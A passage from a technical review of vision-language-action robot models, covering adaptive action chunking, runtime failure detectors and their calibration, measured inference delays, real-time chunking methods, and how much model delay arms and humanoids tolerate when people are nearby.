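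On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, a fixed horizon of 50 actions succeeded in 65.4% of runs and the adaptive version in 73.1%, with 5,000 runs per method. Part of that gain could come from the adaptive version's extra computing time. A fixed horizon of 30 actions, which used the same average computing time per step as the adaptive version, succeeded in 69.4% of runs, 3.7 percentage points less than the adaptive version.

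The gains were larger on a real arm when people moved objects or targets by hand during the task. Success rose from 40.0% to 68.3% over 60 trials per method, compared with a rise from 70.0% to 78.3% for ordinary picking and placing. This is one of the few tests in which the scene really changed. People's hands presumably entered the workspace, but the study measured task completion, not how close the robot came to people.

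Other methods set the horizon once, when the chunk is generated. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, sample 20 chunks from the same observation and measure how much they disagree at each position, using entropy. If $\bar{E}_h$ is the average entropy of the first $h$ actions, the robot executes

$$h^* = \max\left(\arg\max_h\,(\bar{E}_{h+1} - \bar{E}_h),\; \xi\right)$$

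actions, where $\xi$ is a minimum length. In other words, it stops just before the largest jump in average disagreement. In practice the horizon was long while the gripper approached an object, short around the grasp and long again afterwards.

*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra samples. It scores each candidate horizon by how much the rapid variations within the chunk change during the refining steps, and by how uneven the speed becomes when the new actions follow the motion already executed. A running memory of earlier scores smooths the choice, and the number of actions the robot executes is a weighted average of the candidate horizons.

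| Method | Uses images taken during the chunk | Simulation: fixed, adaptive | Real robot: fixed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Corrector | Yes | 69.4%, 73.1% | 55.6%, 73.3% |
| Adaptive Action Chunking | No | 61.2%, 62.0% | 67%, 82% |
| ChunkTrust | No | 56.7%, 63.5% | 50.4%, 57.5% (partial credit) |

In simulation, Adaptive Action Chunking did only slightly better than the best fixed horizon that Liang and colleagues tried. The gain on the real robot looks larger, at 49 successes in 60 trials instead of 40, but it could still be chance. The method also helped only a little when they shifted the objects' starting positions in simulation. At the largest shift, success with π0.5 rose from 9.5% to 11.8%, and success with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 stayed at zero.

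ChunkTrust improves results on average but worsens them in some cases. In the standard setting, π0's success rate at placing a can in a basket fell from 33% to 22% with ChunkTrust.

The table's column about new images matters most for a person near the robot. Adaptive Action Chunking and ChunkTrust can shorten a chunk when the model's uncertainty is high at the start, but a hand that enters the workspace while the chunk is running has no effect on it. These methods reduce the average time between images but not the maximum, so the worst-case reaction time stays the same unless the designers also lower the maximum horizon. In one simulated test of ChunkTrust with 200 ms of added delay, the robot still acted on images that were 3.1 seconds old on average, down from 4.9 seconds.

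The signals are also relative, which is reasonable for choosing a horizon, but none of them shows that a chunk is good enough to execute at all. Adaptive Action Chunking uses only differences in entropy, so if the spread of all 20 sampled motions doubled at every position, the horizon would stay the same. ChunkTrust rescales its scores among the candidates, so the best candidate scores well on a signal even if all of them are poor. VLA-Corrector compares each mismatch with recent ones, so a problem that builds up slowly raises the threshold for detecting it.

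### Detecting failures while the robot runs

Failure detectors compute a score during the run and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The robot can then stop, retreat or ask for help. Tests of these detectors measure how many failing runs they catch, how many successful runs they interrupt, and how early they raise the alarm.

Sentinel, introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), runs two failure detectors in parallel. The first, STAC, measures how much the planned actions differ between consecutive model calls over the time steps both plans cover. Large differences indicate erratic behaviour. A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by pushing steadily against a closed drawer, so the second detector uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress on the task.

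STAC has trouble with legitimate choices between plans, because a robot that can go either left or right also switches between plans. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) addresses this with FIPER, which combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the observation is. A small network is trained on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network, and its error is larger on images unlike those it trained on. The second is the entropy of many sampled chunks, which is low when the plans form two tight clusters, one left and one right, and high when they are widely scattered. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals cross their thresholds.

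The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only examples of success. In its simplest version, engineers record the highest score in each of $n$ successful runs. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score exceeds all $n$ earlier ones with probability at most $1/(n+1)$. Ten runs therefore limit false alarms to about 9%, and a limit of 1% takes 99 runs.

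Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, and caused failures by changing such things as the size of the blocks or the starting shape of a rope. The results depended heavily on the alarm rule:

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, simple time-varying threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run time |
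| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

They chose the first rule because it gives the best balance of accuracy and speed, but it is the only threshold type in the table that their false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. With the conformal band, which it does cover, the detector missed more than a quarter of the failures. False alarms also exceeded the limits of 1% to 10% they had set, probably in part because many of the successful test runs were under changed conditions.

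An alarm's timing is hard to interpret, because a warning a third of the way through a run may come before or after the robot drops the cup. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore used an AI model to mark, in videos of failed runs, when each mistake became apparent. They count a detection only if the alarm came at or before that point.

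Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the VLA's internal features at every call. It learns only from the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it learns warning signs rather than what a failure looks like. On a real robot, it detected 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks, averaged over thresholds with false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On a task it hadn't trained on, it detected only 25.8% in time, which was still slightly better than the other detectors in the comparison.

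All of these studies count task failures, including harmless ones such as a missed grasp. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts hazards instead. It distinguishes body hazards, where the arm collides, gets stuck or moves uncontrollably, from object hazards, where something falls or tips over. When the predicted risk is high, the robot returns to an earlier position with low predicted risk and calls the model again.

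In 384 simulated runs with π0, the share with a body hazard fell from 20.8% to 5.2%, and the share with an object hazard fell from 30.2% to 6.8%. Task success barely changed. Lou and colleagues also tested SAFE, an earlier detector that reads the VLA's internal features. When it triggered a stop, it prevented body hazards slightly better than SafeLoop, but its score often rose only after an object had fallen.

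This is more useful evidence for a safety case than another success rate, because it counts the events the case is about. But one run in twenty still had a body hazard, and SafeLoop decides only about once a second whether to intervene. Moving back can also be unsafe, since a person may have stepped into the space the arm just left.

### When conditions differ from the calibration runs

Two of the signals above are unreliable when conditions change, such as when a person reaches into the workspace. Samples can agree even when the model is wrong. If no demonstration included a hand, all 20 sampled chunks may pass through the person's hand in nearly the same way. In 1,600 simulated runs with a fixed horizon, Huang and colleagues found that 97.4% of the runs with both of ChunkTrust's risk signals high failed, but so did 50.2% of those with both low. They state that their score is not a calibrated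 probability of success.

Unfamiliarity is a more promising signal, because a hand probably looks different from anything in the successful runs. But FIPER raises an alarm only if the sampled actions are also scattered. This is meant to prevent alarms over harmless novelty, such as a new tablecloth, but it would also prevent an alarm over a hand if the sampled actions were similar to each other. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm for either signal when failures could endanger people. In their tests, this would have interrupted more than half of the successful runs.

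Calibrating a detector with conformal prediction limits false alarms on successful runs, but not the number of failures the detector misses. Even the limit on false alarms requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges this condition for its own detector, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions. The latter also avoids thresholds that vary over the run, because changed conditions can make the robot faster or slower, so that the threshold no longer matches the robot's progress through the task. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a varying threshold calibrated on successful runs of familiar tasks.

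Podolinsky and colleagues measured how well the guarantees hold on new tasks. Their method, Learn-then-Test, limits both false alarms and late or missed detections, and gives no threshold if the data can't support one. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test settings, depending on the target. Where it gave a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases and the detection limit in 57% to 90%. The standard conformal threshold kept its false alarm limit in at most 21% of cases on new tasks.

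A method that can decline is useful because it warns designers before they deploy the robot. But these limits were lenient, allowing false alarms in 10% to 50% of successful runs. A guarantee that may fail on a new task also can't support a claim about people's safety. None of these studies tested with a person in the workspace, which is a bigger change than a new task.

A failure detector's alarms are less informative when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its runs, and a detector catches 90% of the failures but also raises false alarms in 10% of the successes. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 9 failures and 99 successes. Only one alarm in 12 is real, so operators would probably start to ignore them.

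VLA-TuG is also limited by speed, because it computes a new score only when the VLA runs, which was every 400 ms in its main simulated tests. If a hand enters the scene just after an image is taken, the detector and the model both have to wait for the next image. The detector also uses the model's cameras and internal features, so a dirty lens could disable both at once. Engineers writing a safety case therefore can't multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

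A detector can still support the more modest claim that the arm gets into hazardous situations less often and so relies on its safety layer less often. To support this claim, the designers should count hazards, as Lou and colleagues did, under the conditions at the actual site. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of hazards, they would need it to catch about 300 in a row in time. The claim that the arm won't harm a person needs protection that doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors, such as a reachability check on where the arm could go before it stops.

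## What measurements on real robots show about slow models and fast control

A model can change the robot's course or flag a problem with its own plan only when an inference call finishes. Measurements on real robots show how long these calls take and how well the robot can keep working during them.

### Measured delays

Running the model is only part of the delay. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) breaks down the delay for two robots that reached the same model over a network. The model took 97 ms in both cases. For a robot fixed in place, the network took 6.9 ms, resizing the images 1.4 ms and everything else 3.0 ms. For a mobile robot, the network took 21 ms, resizing the images 11 ms and everything else 9.7 ms. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured even more delay outside the model in *FutureRTC*. π0.5 took 99 ms, the local network 40 ms,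 and processing data and writing logs to disk 30 ms.

A model can run much more slowly on a cheaper graphics card. Lu and colleagues measured 80 ms for π0.5 on an RTX 4090 and 303 ms on an RTX 4060. Li, Guo and colleagues (*CT-VAM*, 2026) couldn't run π0 on a Jetson Orin NX, a small onboard computer, because the model didn't fit in its memory. Their own model, which is about a fiftieth of the size and takes a task number instead of a written instruction, needed at least 200 ms on the same computer.

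Better hardware doesn't remove the delay either. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports 108 ms for the newer π0.6 on an H100, a data-centre card. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 74 ms for the undivided version of its model, almost the same time as π0 took on a similar card two years earlier.

| Model | Hardware | Commands per second | Delay | Measured by |
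|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with real-time chunking | Remote computer | 50 | 108 ms, network included | Physical Intelligence, June 2025 |
| π0.6 | Remote H100 | 50 | 108 ms, network included | Black and colleagues, December 2025 |
| π0.5 | RTX 4090 | 30 | 80 ms | Lu and colleagues, 2026 |
| π0.5 | RTX 4060 | 30 | 303 ms | Lu and colleagues, 2026 |
| π0 | RTX 4080 | 20 | 117 ms | Li and colleagues, June 2026 |
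| CT-VAM | Jetson Orin NX | 20 | 201 to 256 ms | Li and colleagues, June 2026 |
| π0.5 | Remote computer | 30 | 170 ms, network included | Jiang and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Leap-VLA, undivided | RTX 4090D | 20 | 74 ms | Yang and colleagues, November 2026 |

Every delay in the table is longer than the gap between two commands, so the robot must either wait or keep moving on an old plan. Physical Intelligence's robots waited at first. Each chunk then began from rest, so a mismatch between two chunks couldn't jerk the arm. But the model had learned from demonstrations without such pauses, so the arm's motion differed from the training data, and larger models would have made the pauses longer.

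### Real-time chunking

To keep the arm moving, Black and colleagues used inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. In real-time chunking, the model treats the old plan as the existing part and fills in the new plan to match it.

The example arm uses chunks of 50 actions. Once it has executed 25 actions since the last call began, it takes a new image and starts the next call, with 25 old actions left. The call is expected to last six actions, so the next six old actions will certainly run, and the software freezes them. The new chunk also covers the time in which those six run, so its own first six actions will be out of date when it arrives and will never run. They matter only because the model has to make the seventh action follow on from them.

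The software could match the new chunk to the frozen actions alone, but six actions are a weak constraint. The new chunk might copy them and then swing round the other side of an obstacle. Black and colleagues therefore also pull the new chunk towards the other 19 old actions, with weights that fade. If $i$ counts the actions from zero, the weights for this arm are

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < 6 \\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & 6 \le i < 25 \\[2pt] 0 & i \ge 25 \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{25-i}{20}$$

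The seventh action has a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.19 and the twenty-fifth almost zero. The last 25 actions extend beyond the old plan, so the model generates them freely.

The weights take effect during the refining steps. At each step, the software uses the current velocity $v$ to estimate the finished chunk, $\hat{A} = A + (1-\tau)v$, and compares it with the old actions $Y$. It then works backwards through the network to find out which change to the half-finished chunk $A$ would bring the result closer to $Y$, and adds that change to the velocity:

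$$v' = v + \min\left(\beta,\; \frac{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}{\tau(1-\tau)}\right)(Y-\hat{A})^\top\, \mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat{A}}{\partial A}$$

The fraction is infinite at the first step, where $\tau = 0$, so the cap $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull there. Without the cap, the method became unstable with the small number of steps that robots use. These calls take longer than ordinary ones because they also work backwards through the network.

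Black and colleagues first tested this in Kinetix, a physics simulator, because existing benchmarks mostly involve objects that stay still. They used 12 tasks with throwing, catching and balancing, added random noise to the actions, and simulated delays of zero to four steps with chunks of eight actions. Each data point comes from 2,048 runs. Real-time chunking performed best under delay. Its lead over Bidirectional Decoding, which picks the most consistent of many sampled chunks, widened as the delay grew, even though Bidirectional Decoding generated 64 chunks per call. Averaging overlapping chunks did badly even without any delay.

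With a delay of one step, real-time chunking also solved more tasks as it executed fewer actions per call. The demonstrations came from trained policies, which presumably don't pause and fidget as human operators do, so the result fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that these habits are what make longer stretches of actions useful.

The robot test ran π0.5 on a two-armed system in six tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding assorted laundry and putting dishes in a sink. The 480 runs took 28 hours of robot time, and a delay of 0, 100 or 200 ms was added to every call to the model. Performance was scored as throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time it took.

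Real-time chunking had the same throughput at all three settings, even with a total delay of more than 300 ms, while synchronous execution got steadily slower as the delay grew. The pauses in synchronous execution explain only part of the difference. When Black and colleagues excluded them from the measured time, real-time chunking still completed more of the task in the same time, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. It had a large advantage on the match task, the only one that allowed no second attempt.

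The two methods that averaged overlapping chunks failed in a way that matters more for safety. With 100 or 200 ms of added delay, they made the robot shake enough to trigger its protective stop, which is why the total is 480 runs and not 720. The model was the same in every condition, so the dangerous motion came from the combination of the delay and the code that combined the chunks. A safety case therefore has to cover the execution software and the network as well as the model, and a change to the software or the network should reopen it.

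In December 2025, Black and colleagues published a version that moves the extra work into training. For each training example, they pick a delay $d$ at random and give the network the first $d$ demonstrated actions without noise. The network generates the rest, and only the rest counts towards the training error. On the robot, the software puts the frozen actions at the start of the sequence in the same way. The network has learned to continue from them, so it needs no backward pass.

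This reduced the total delay for π0.6 from 135 to 108 ms. In Kinetix, the new version solved more tasks than the original at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly fewer at zero and one. On a real robot that folded cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions were about equally fast and successful, and both were faster than synchronous execution. But the new version can't use fading weights, and it handles only the delays in its training data, which for π0.6 went up to ten actions, or 200 ms.

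### Responding sooner

Real-time chunking does nothing to shorten the wait for a response. FASTER, Lu and colleagues' method of finishing the first actions early, does. With ten steps and 50 actions, the action at position $i$ is ready when $\tau$ reaches

$$\tau_i = 0.1 + 0.9\left(\frac{i}{49}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where designers choose $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the first action is ready after one step, the thirteenth after six and the last after ten. The server sends each action to the robot as soon as it is ready. It also stops refining once it has finished all the actions that the robot will use before the next chunk. Because existing models have learned to refine all actions at the same pace, they need fine-tuning on a mixture of the old and new schedules.

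The first action now takes a tenth of the refining steps, but the delay falls by much less than a factor of ten, because the model still has to process the images and the instruction. Lu and colleagues calculated mean reaction times from their measured delays, using the shortest cycle that each method could sustain:

| Model and graphics card | Delay to first action, usual | With FASTER | Mean reaction time, synchronous | Asynchronous | With FASTER |
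|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 80 ms | 62 ms | 170 ms | 130 ms | 112 ms |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 303 ms | 239 ms | 622 ms | 470 ms | 372 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 114 ms | 45 ms | 237 ms | 180 ms | 78 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 400 ms | 129 ms | 799 ms | 600 ms | 229 ms |

X-VLA gains more from FASTER than π0.5 does because it spends a larger share of its time on refining. X-VLA's slowest response with FASTER is quicker than its fastest response with the ordinary asynchronous version. For π0.5 on the faster card, the two ranges of response times overlap, and the ordinary asynchronous version would still respond first to about one event in three.

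π0.5 also learned to play table tennis on a six-joint arm from about 14 minutes of demonstrations. With synchronous execution, the arm failed to respond to incoming balls. Simple asynchronous execution and the training-time version of real-time chunking have the same timing, but real-time chunking scored somewhat higher because its swing was smoother. FASTER scored highest on both graphics cards. The arm started moving earlier, which left time to turn the racket and build up speed before the ball arrived.

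A late response directly hurts performance in this task, unlike in most of these trials, and the trial separates the benefit of a smooth swing from that of an early one. But all the demonstrations were of hitting balls, so the trial doesn't show how the arm would respond to a spectator's hand.

Vaaler, Job and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control*, went further and replanned before every action. They first had to reduce generation to a single step, which in ordinary flow matching would land on the average of the demonstrated routes. Mean Flow avoids this by training the network to output the average velocity along the whole curved path that many small steps would have followed:

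$$u = \frac{1}{r-s}\int_s^r v\,d\tau$$

One jump with $u$ from $s=0$ to $r=1$ should then land where the small steps would have ended, on one route or the other.

Vaaler and colleagues keep the robot from alternating between routes by starting each new plan from the previous one, shifted forward by one action, with noise added that increases towards the end. The next action starts as roughly half old plan and half noise, and the last action starts as pure noise. The robot therefore keeps to its immediate plan but can still change the later part.

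On an RTX 3090, a call took 14 ms, compared with 54 ms for ordinary flow matching and 79 ms for flow matching with real-time chunking. These policies are small and have no language model, so the relative speedup would be smaller for a large VLA.

| Success or score on real robots | Flow matching, 8 actions per call | With real-time chunking | Adaptive Mean Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (20 trials) | 35% | 35% | 60% |
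| Putting a lid on a box (20 trials, partial credit) | 48% | 43% | 58% |
| Picking a block off a moving belt (40 trials) | 48% | 40% | 55% |

With so few trials, differences of this size could be chance. The difference in reaction time is much clearer. At ten commands a second, the formula for asynchronous execution gives a worst-case reaction time of 114 ms for Adaptive Mean Flow and 854 ms for flow matching with eight actions per call. Their success rates on the moving belt differ by only seven points, so task success is a poor measure of how quickly a robot can respond, even in a task with a moving object.

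The new method also sometimes got stuck. In almost all its failures with the lid, the gripper put the lid in the right place but never let go. Starting from the previous plan suits smooth arm movements, but a gripper command is either open or closed, and a bias towards the last command can keep the gripper closed. That would be a serious fault if the gripper had closed on someone's finger.

### Working with old images

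An asynchronous robot always starts a chunk in a slightly different scene from the one in the image used to generate it. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict the scene at the start of the chunk. Their method, FutureRTC, leaves the VLA unchanged and adds two small networks in front of it.

The first predicts the arm's position by adding the frozen actions to the last measured position and correcting for the usual gap between commanded and actual motion. The second predicts what the cameras will see, using the VLA's internal image features instead of pixels. It moves the arm's features to where the arm will be and fills in the parts of the scene that the arm's movement will uncover. The VLA then plans as if these predictions were a new observation. Together, the two predictions add only 3.6 ms to a call to π0.5.

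They tested it on the simulated LIBERO tasks. In one comparison, they gave π0.5 the true future observation, which is possible only in simulation:

| Success rate of π0.5 | Delay of 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chunks without smoothing | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
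| True future observation | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

The last row shows that asynchronous execution does not lower the success rate in these tasks if the observation is correct. Nearly all of the drop in success comes from the outdated image. When π0.5 received the true future image with an old arm position, it still succeeded in at least 95.4% of runs.

Delay did not affect real-time chunking in Black and colleagues' robot test, but here the method did hardly better than switching without any smoothing. One reason is that the delays here were longer. LIBERO usually runs at 20 commands a second, so a 20-step delay lasts a full second, about three times the longest delay in the robot test. But success was already nearly seven points lower at five steps, or a quarter of a second. Black and colleagues' tasks also allowed up to five minutes and, with one exception, unlimited retries,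 so the robot could recover from a poor grasp. Their result is good evidence that delay need not slow a robot down, but weaker evidence that it doesn't reduce precision.

On a real two-armed robot, FutureRTC had the highest success rates in stacking plates, folding a towel and hanging up cups, with 20 trials per task and delays of about 170 and 320 ms. Only the robot moved things in these scenes, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle when other agents move independently. If a person reaches in just after the cameras capture an image, the predicted scene will show the arm in the right place but won't include the person's hand, because the cameras haven't recorded it yet.

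A more direct remedy is to split the model in two and give the faster part fresh images. Yang and colleagues describe Figure's Helix as running a 7-billion-parameter language model at 7 to 9 Hz and an 80-million-parameter network at 200 Hz. The language model passes its output to the smaller network as a single list of numbers.

Leap-VLA connects its two halves more closely. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters processes the scene and the instruction every 0.5 to 2 seconds and stores the resulting features. A separate action network generates the chunks. At every call it receives the stored features, their age, the joint positions and two new camera frames taken 0.2 seconds apart. Given the age, the network can learn to rely less on older features. A small encoder, which Yang and colleagues had trained on robot videos to estimate motion and depth, processes the frames in a few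 milliseconds.

Splitting the model without special training works badly. On one set of LIBERO tasks, success fell from 97.5% to 61.4% when the large network ran only once every two seconds. Most of the recovery came from training on examples with features up to two seconds old, which raised success to 91.8%. Also giving the action network the age of the features raised it to 92.9%, and greying out part of each old training image, with a larger part for older images, raised it to 95.5%.

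On an RTX 4090D, a call to the split version took 26.7 ms instead of 73.9 ms, and the robot could replan 26 times a second instead of 13.5. A call that coincides with an update of the large network still takes the full 74 ms, so a safety case can't use 26.7 ms as the maximum. Over seven tasks on four real robots, with 50 trials each, the split version succeeded in 90% of trials and a version that ran the large network every time succeeded in 92%, a small difference that may not be real.

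A nearby person's safety depends partly on which half of the model has to recognise them. The action network receives an image of a reaching hand at its next call, and its encoder may well detect the movement. But the vision-language model, the half that might distinguish a hand from a towel, may be using an image up to 1.5 seconds old. No trial included a hand, so the trials don't show whether the action network could respond to one by itself.

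### Smoothness, throughput and reaction time

Researchers often call all of these methods "real-time", but they improve three different things: smoothness (no jerks where one chunk takes over from another), throughput and reaction time.

In Black and colleagues' robot test, 200 ms of added delay had no effect on the throughput of real-time chunking, but the arm was carrying out actions from a plan that was up to 0.8 seconds old. By the formula for asynchronous execution, the added delay raises the worst-case reaction time from 615 to 815 ms. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels another 40 cm in those extra 200 ms.

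The arm probably responds even later than the formula predicts. The formula counts the first action from a new image as a response, but real-time chunking pulls that action towards the old plan with almost full strength. If a hand appears in the new image, the arm's first action may be nearly the same as the one in the old plan. The pull weakens over the next 18 actions, or about a third of a second. Black and colleagues did not measure how long the arm takes to change course after a surprise, so the size of this effect is unknown. The training-time version, which has no fading weights, may respond sooner.

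In a similar example from Li and colleagues on the small Jetson computer, computing the next chunk during the movement cut a pouring task from 10.2 to 7.2 seconds. Each call still took 201 ms, so most of the gain came from using the waiting time rather than from getting new observations sooner.

Higher throughput can make the robot more dangerous. *Same Path, Less Time*, a simulation study, raises throughput partly by moving the arm along its planned path faster than the demonstrator did. It reports a 33% throughput gain for π0.5 over the best other deployable method, with no loss of success. But an arm that moves twice as fast travels twice as far before it can respond, and hits with four times the kinetic energy.

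Smoothness is more closely related to safety than throughput is, because a jerk can exceed a speed or force limit, as the protective stops showed. But a smooth movement towards someone's face is more dangerous than an abrupt stop. A safety case should therefore include separate evidence for throughput, smoothness and safety.

### Trials without people

None of these trials tested what happens when a person reaches into the workspace. The closest was a real-world Leap-VLA task in which a robot places a bottle upright. A person handed over the bottle and stood it up again between rounds, but Yang and colleagues scored only the parts in which the robot worked alone.

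The trials also used steady delays. Black and colleagues added the same 100 or 200 ms to every call, whereas a real network may work normally for hours and then stall. Suppose ten calls in a row each last as long as six actions, and the next lasts as long as ten. Real-time chunking has frozen six actions, but the arm has executed ten old ones by the time the new chunk arrives. The arm joins the new chunk at the eleventh action, where the pull towards the old plan has fallen to about half, so a jump is more likely. For the training-time version on π0.6, a 100 ms stall on top of the usual 108 ms makes the total delay longer than any in its training data. The published trials did not test either case.

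The studies recorded success, duration and sometimes acceleration, but not the contact forces, pressures or distances to a person that would help assess harm. They were also short for safety evidence. Even if no dangerous movement had occurred in Black and colleagues' 28 hours, the data would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one every nine hours.

Responding early helps only if the model has learned a suitable response. Yang and colleagues found that their model had not learned to stop. When they gave it instructions about objects that weren't there, it almost always kept moving, and it picked up unrelated things or knocked them over. They note that it was trained only on successful demonstrations, none of which showed a case where the right action was to do nothing. Adding examples in which the robot stays still reduced the unwanted movement by more than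 half. When they also trained the model to describe the scene and judge whether it matched the instruction, the unwanted movement stopped, and the robot still completed all 20 feasible trials.

This was in simulation, with a missing bottle rather than a hand. But the same method could teach a robot to hold still when a person reaches in. Engineers could test this without risk to anyone by pushing a dummy hand into the workspace at random moments and logging the time until the arm changes course, the remaining distance and the force of any contact.

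## Which robots can use slow trajectory generators

Most of the robots in these measurements were arms on fixed or slow-moving bases, which tolerate slow models unusually well. Other machines can fall over, drift off course or hit something in the time that one model call takes. Four questions help to estimate how much delay a machine can tolerate:

- Does it stay put when commands stop arriving?
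- How fast does an uncorrected error grow?
- How fast does the scene change?
- Is stopping safe?

The table gives rough answers for machines that have only basic motor controllers under the model.

| Machine | When commands stop | Uncorrected error | Scene | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-controlled arm | Holds its position | Usually stays about the same size | Slow, except for people | Usually safe, unless the arm is pinning someone |
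| Walking humanoid | Falls | Grows several-fold in half a second | Slow, except for people | Safe only in a stable stance |
| Drone | Drifts or falls | Grows with the square of time | Fast, because the drone moves fast | Needs power and room to hover or land |
| Road vehicle | Keeps rolling | Grows with distance | Very fast | Depends on the traffic behind |
| Endoscope | Depends on the type of command | Usually grows slowly | Slow, apart from breathing and heartbeat | Usually safe |

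### Position-controlled arms

In *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026), Truongcao, Nhu and colleagues used π0 to put garlic bulbs and walnuts into a bowl with a Fairino FR5, a typical low-cost industrial arm priced under $4,000. They report that most VLAs run at 3 to 10 Hz, whereas industrial robot controllers need inputs at 500 Hz or more. The arm's tracking controller bridges the gap between these rates.

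On this arm, the slow model mainly made the task take longer. Moving a garlic bulb took 36.8 seconds when the arm waited for each chunk, 29.2 seconds with real-time chunking, and 27.4 seconds after Truongcao and colleagues reorganised the software that ran the two processes in parallel. The delay did no other harm because the garlic didn't move in the meantime.

An arm like this can even use a model on a remote server. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChunkVLA-AM* for additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), where robots could remove finished parts from the printer. A 7-billion-parameter VLA ran on the server, while the computer next to the Fairino FR3 arm had no graphics card. The arm received eight actions per request and carried them all out open-loop before taking a new image and requesting the next eight.

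The demonstrations contained about 25 actions a second, so at that speed a chunk lasts 0.32 seconds. The model took 60 to 80 ms per call, not counting camera or network delays. The formula for synchronous execution then gives a worst-case reaction time of at least 0.44 seconds.

The local computer checked every action before the arm moved. It rejected actions that would take the arm outside the permitted workspace, bring it too close to the build plate, or move the gripper more than 5 mm along any axis. It also rejected chunks that were too old and any command that arrived after an emergency stop. After a rejection or a network timeout, it discarded the rest of the chunk and either requested a new one or ended the run.

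The 5 mm limit helps a safety case because it also limits how far the arm is told to move without a new image. Eight actions can command at most 40 mm along each axis, or 69 mm diagonally, however slow the network is. But Liu and colleagues warn that their limits on action size are not safety guarantees, and none of these checks detects a person.

The arm moved 39 of 42 test blocks successfully. In the other three trials, it didn't control the release height well enough and the block toppled over. The arm had one camera and no touch sensing, so it had to judge from an image when the block had reached the table. A force sensor could have detected the contact directly, and contact-force monitoring is planned.

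### Walking humanoids

A humanoid has to keep correcting its balance. If its centre of mass is 0.7 m above the floor, the pendulum rule from the timing calculations gives a maximum delay of about 90 ms. Developers therefore put a separate balance controller underneath the slow model.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. A planner runs up to ten times a second, each time generating 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of whole-body motion from an operator's commands. A second network turns this motion into joint targets 50 times a second. Another process sends the latest targets to the motors 500 times a second, so most of the targets it sends are repeats.

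The 50 Hz network keeps the robot upright between plans. It receives the joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation and the direction of gravity, and it learned in simulation to recover from random pushes. On the real robot, it completed 123 of 124 test motions. It may recover from a shove, but it has no camera, so it can't avoid walking into someone.

Luo and colleagues also tested the controller with a VLA, GR00T N1.5, in place of the operator. The robot succeeded in an average of 75% of trials over five tasks, such as picking up a soda can and throwing it in a bin. On three of the tasks, success averaged 68% when the VLA produced a compact code that the balance network had learned to decode, and 27% when it produced explicit body poses. Luo and colleagues think that small errors in the explicit poses turned into large errors in the robot's motion. The percentages are uncertain because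 each task had only 10 to 20 trials, but the difference was large on the soda can task, where the robot succeeded in 60% of trials with the code and in none with the explicit poses.

If an external program stops streaming motion to the robot, the software keeps the latest frame as its target, and the 50 Hz network continues to balance the robot. This should work well if the robot is standing on both feet. It is riskier in the middle of a step, or in a task such as opening the bin, where the robot stands on one leg and presses a pedal with the other foot.

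A full stop is worse for a humanoid than for an arm. Any stop switches the G1's joints to pure damping, so they resist movement but no longer hold a position. The robot gives way gently instead of going limp, but it can't stay standing.

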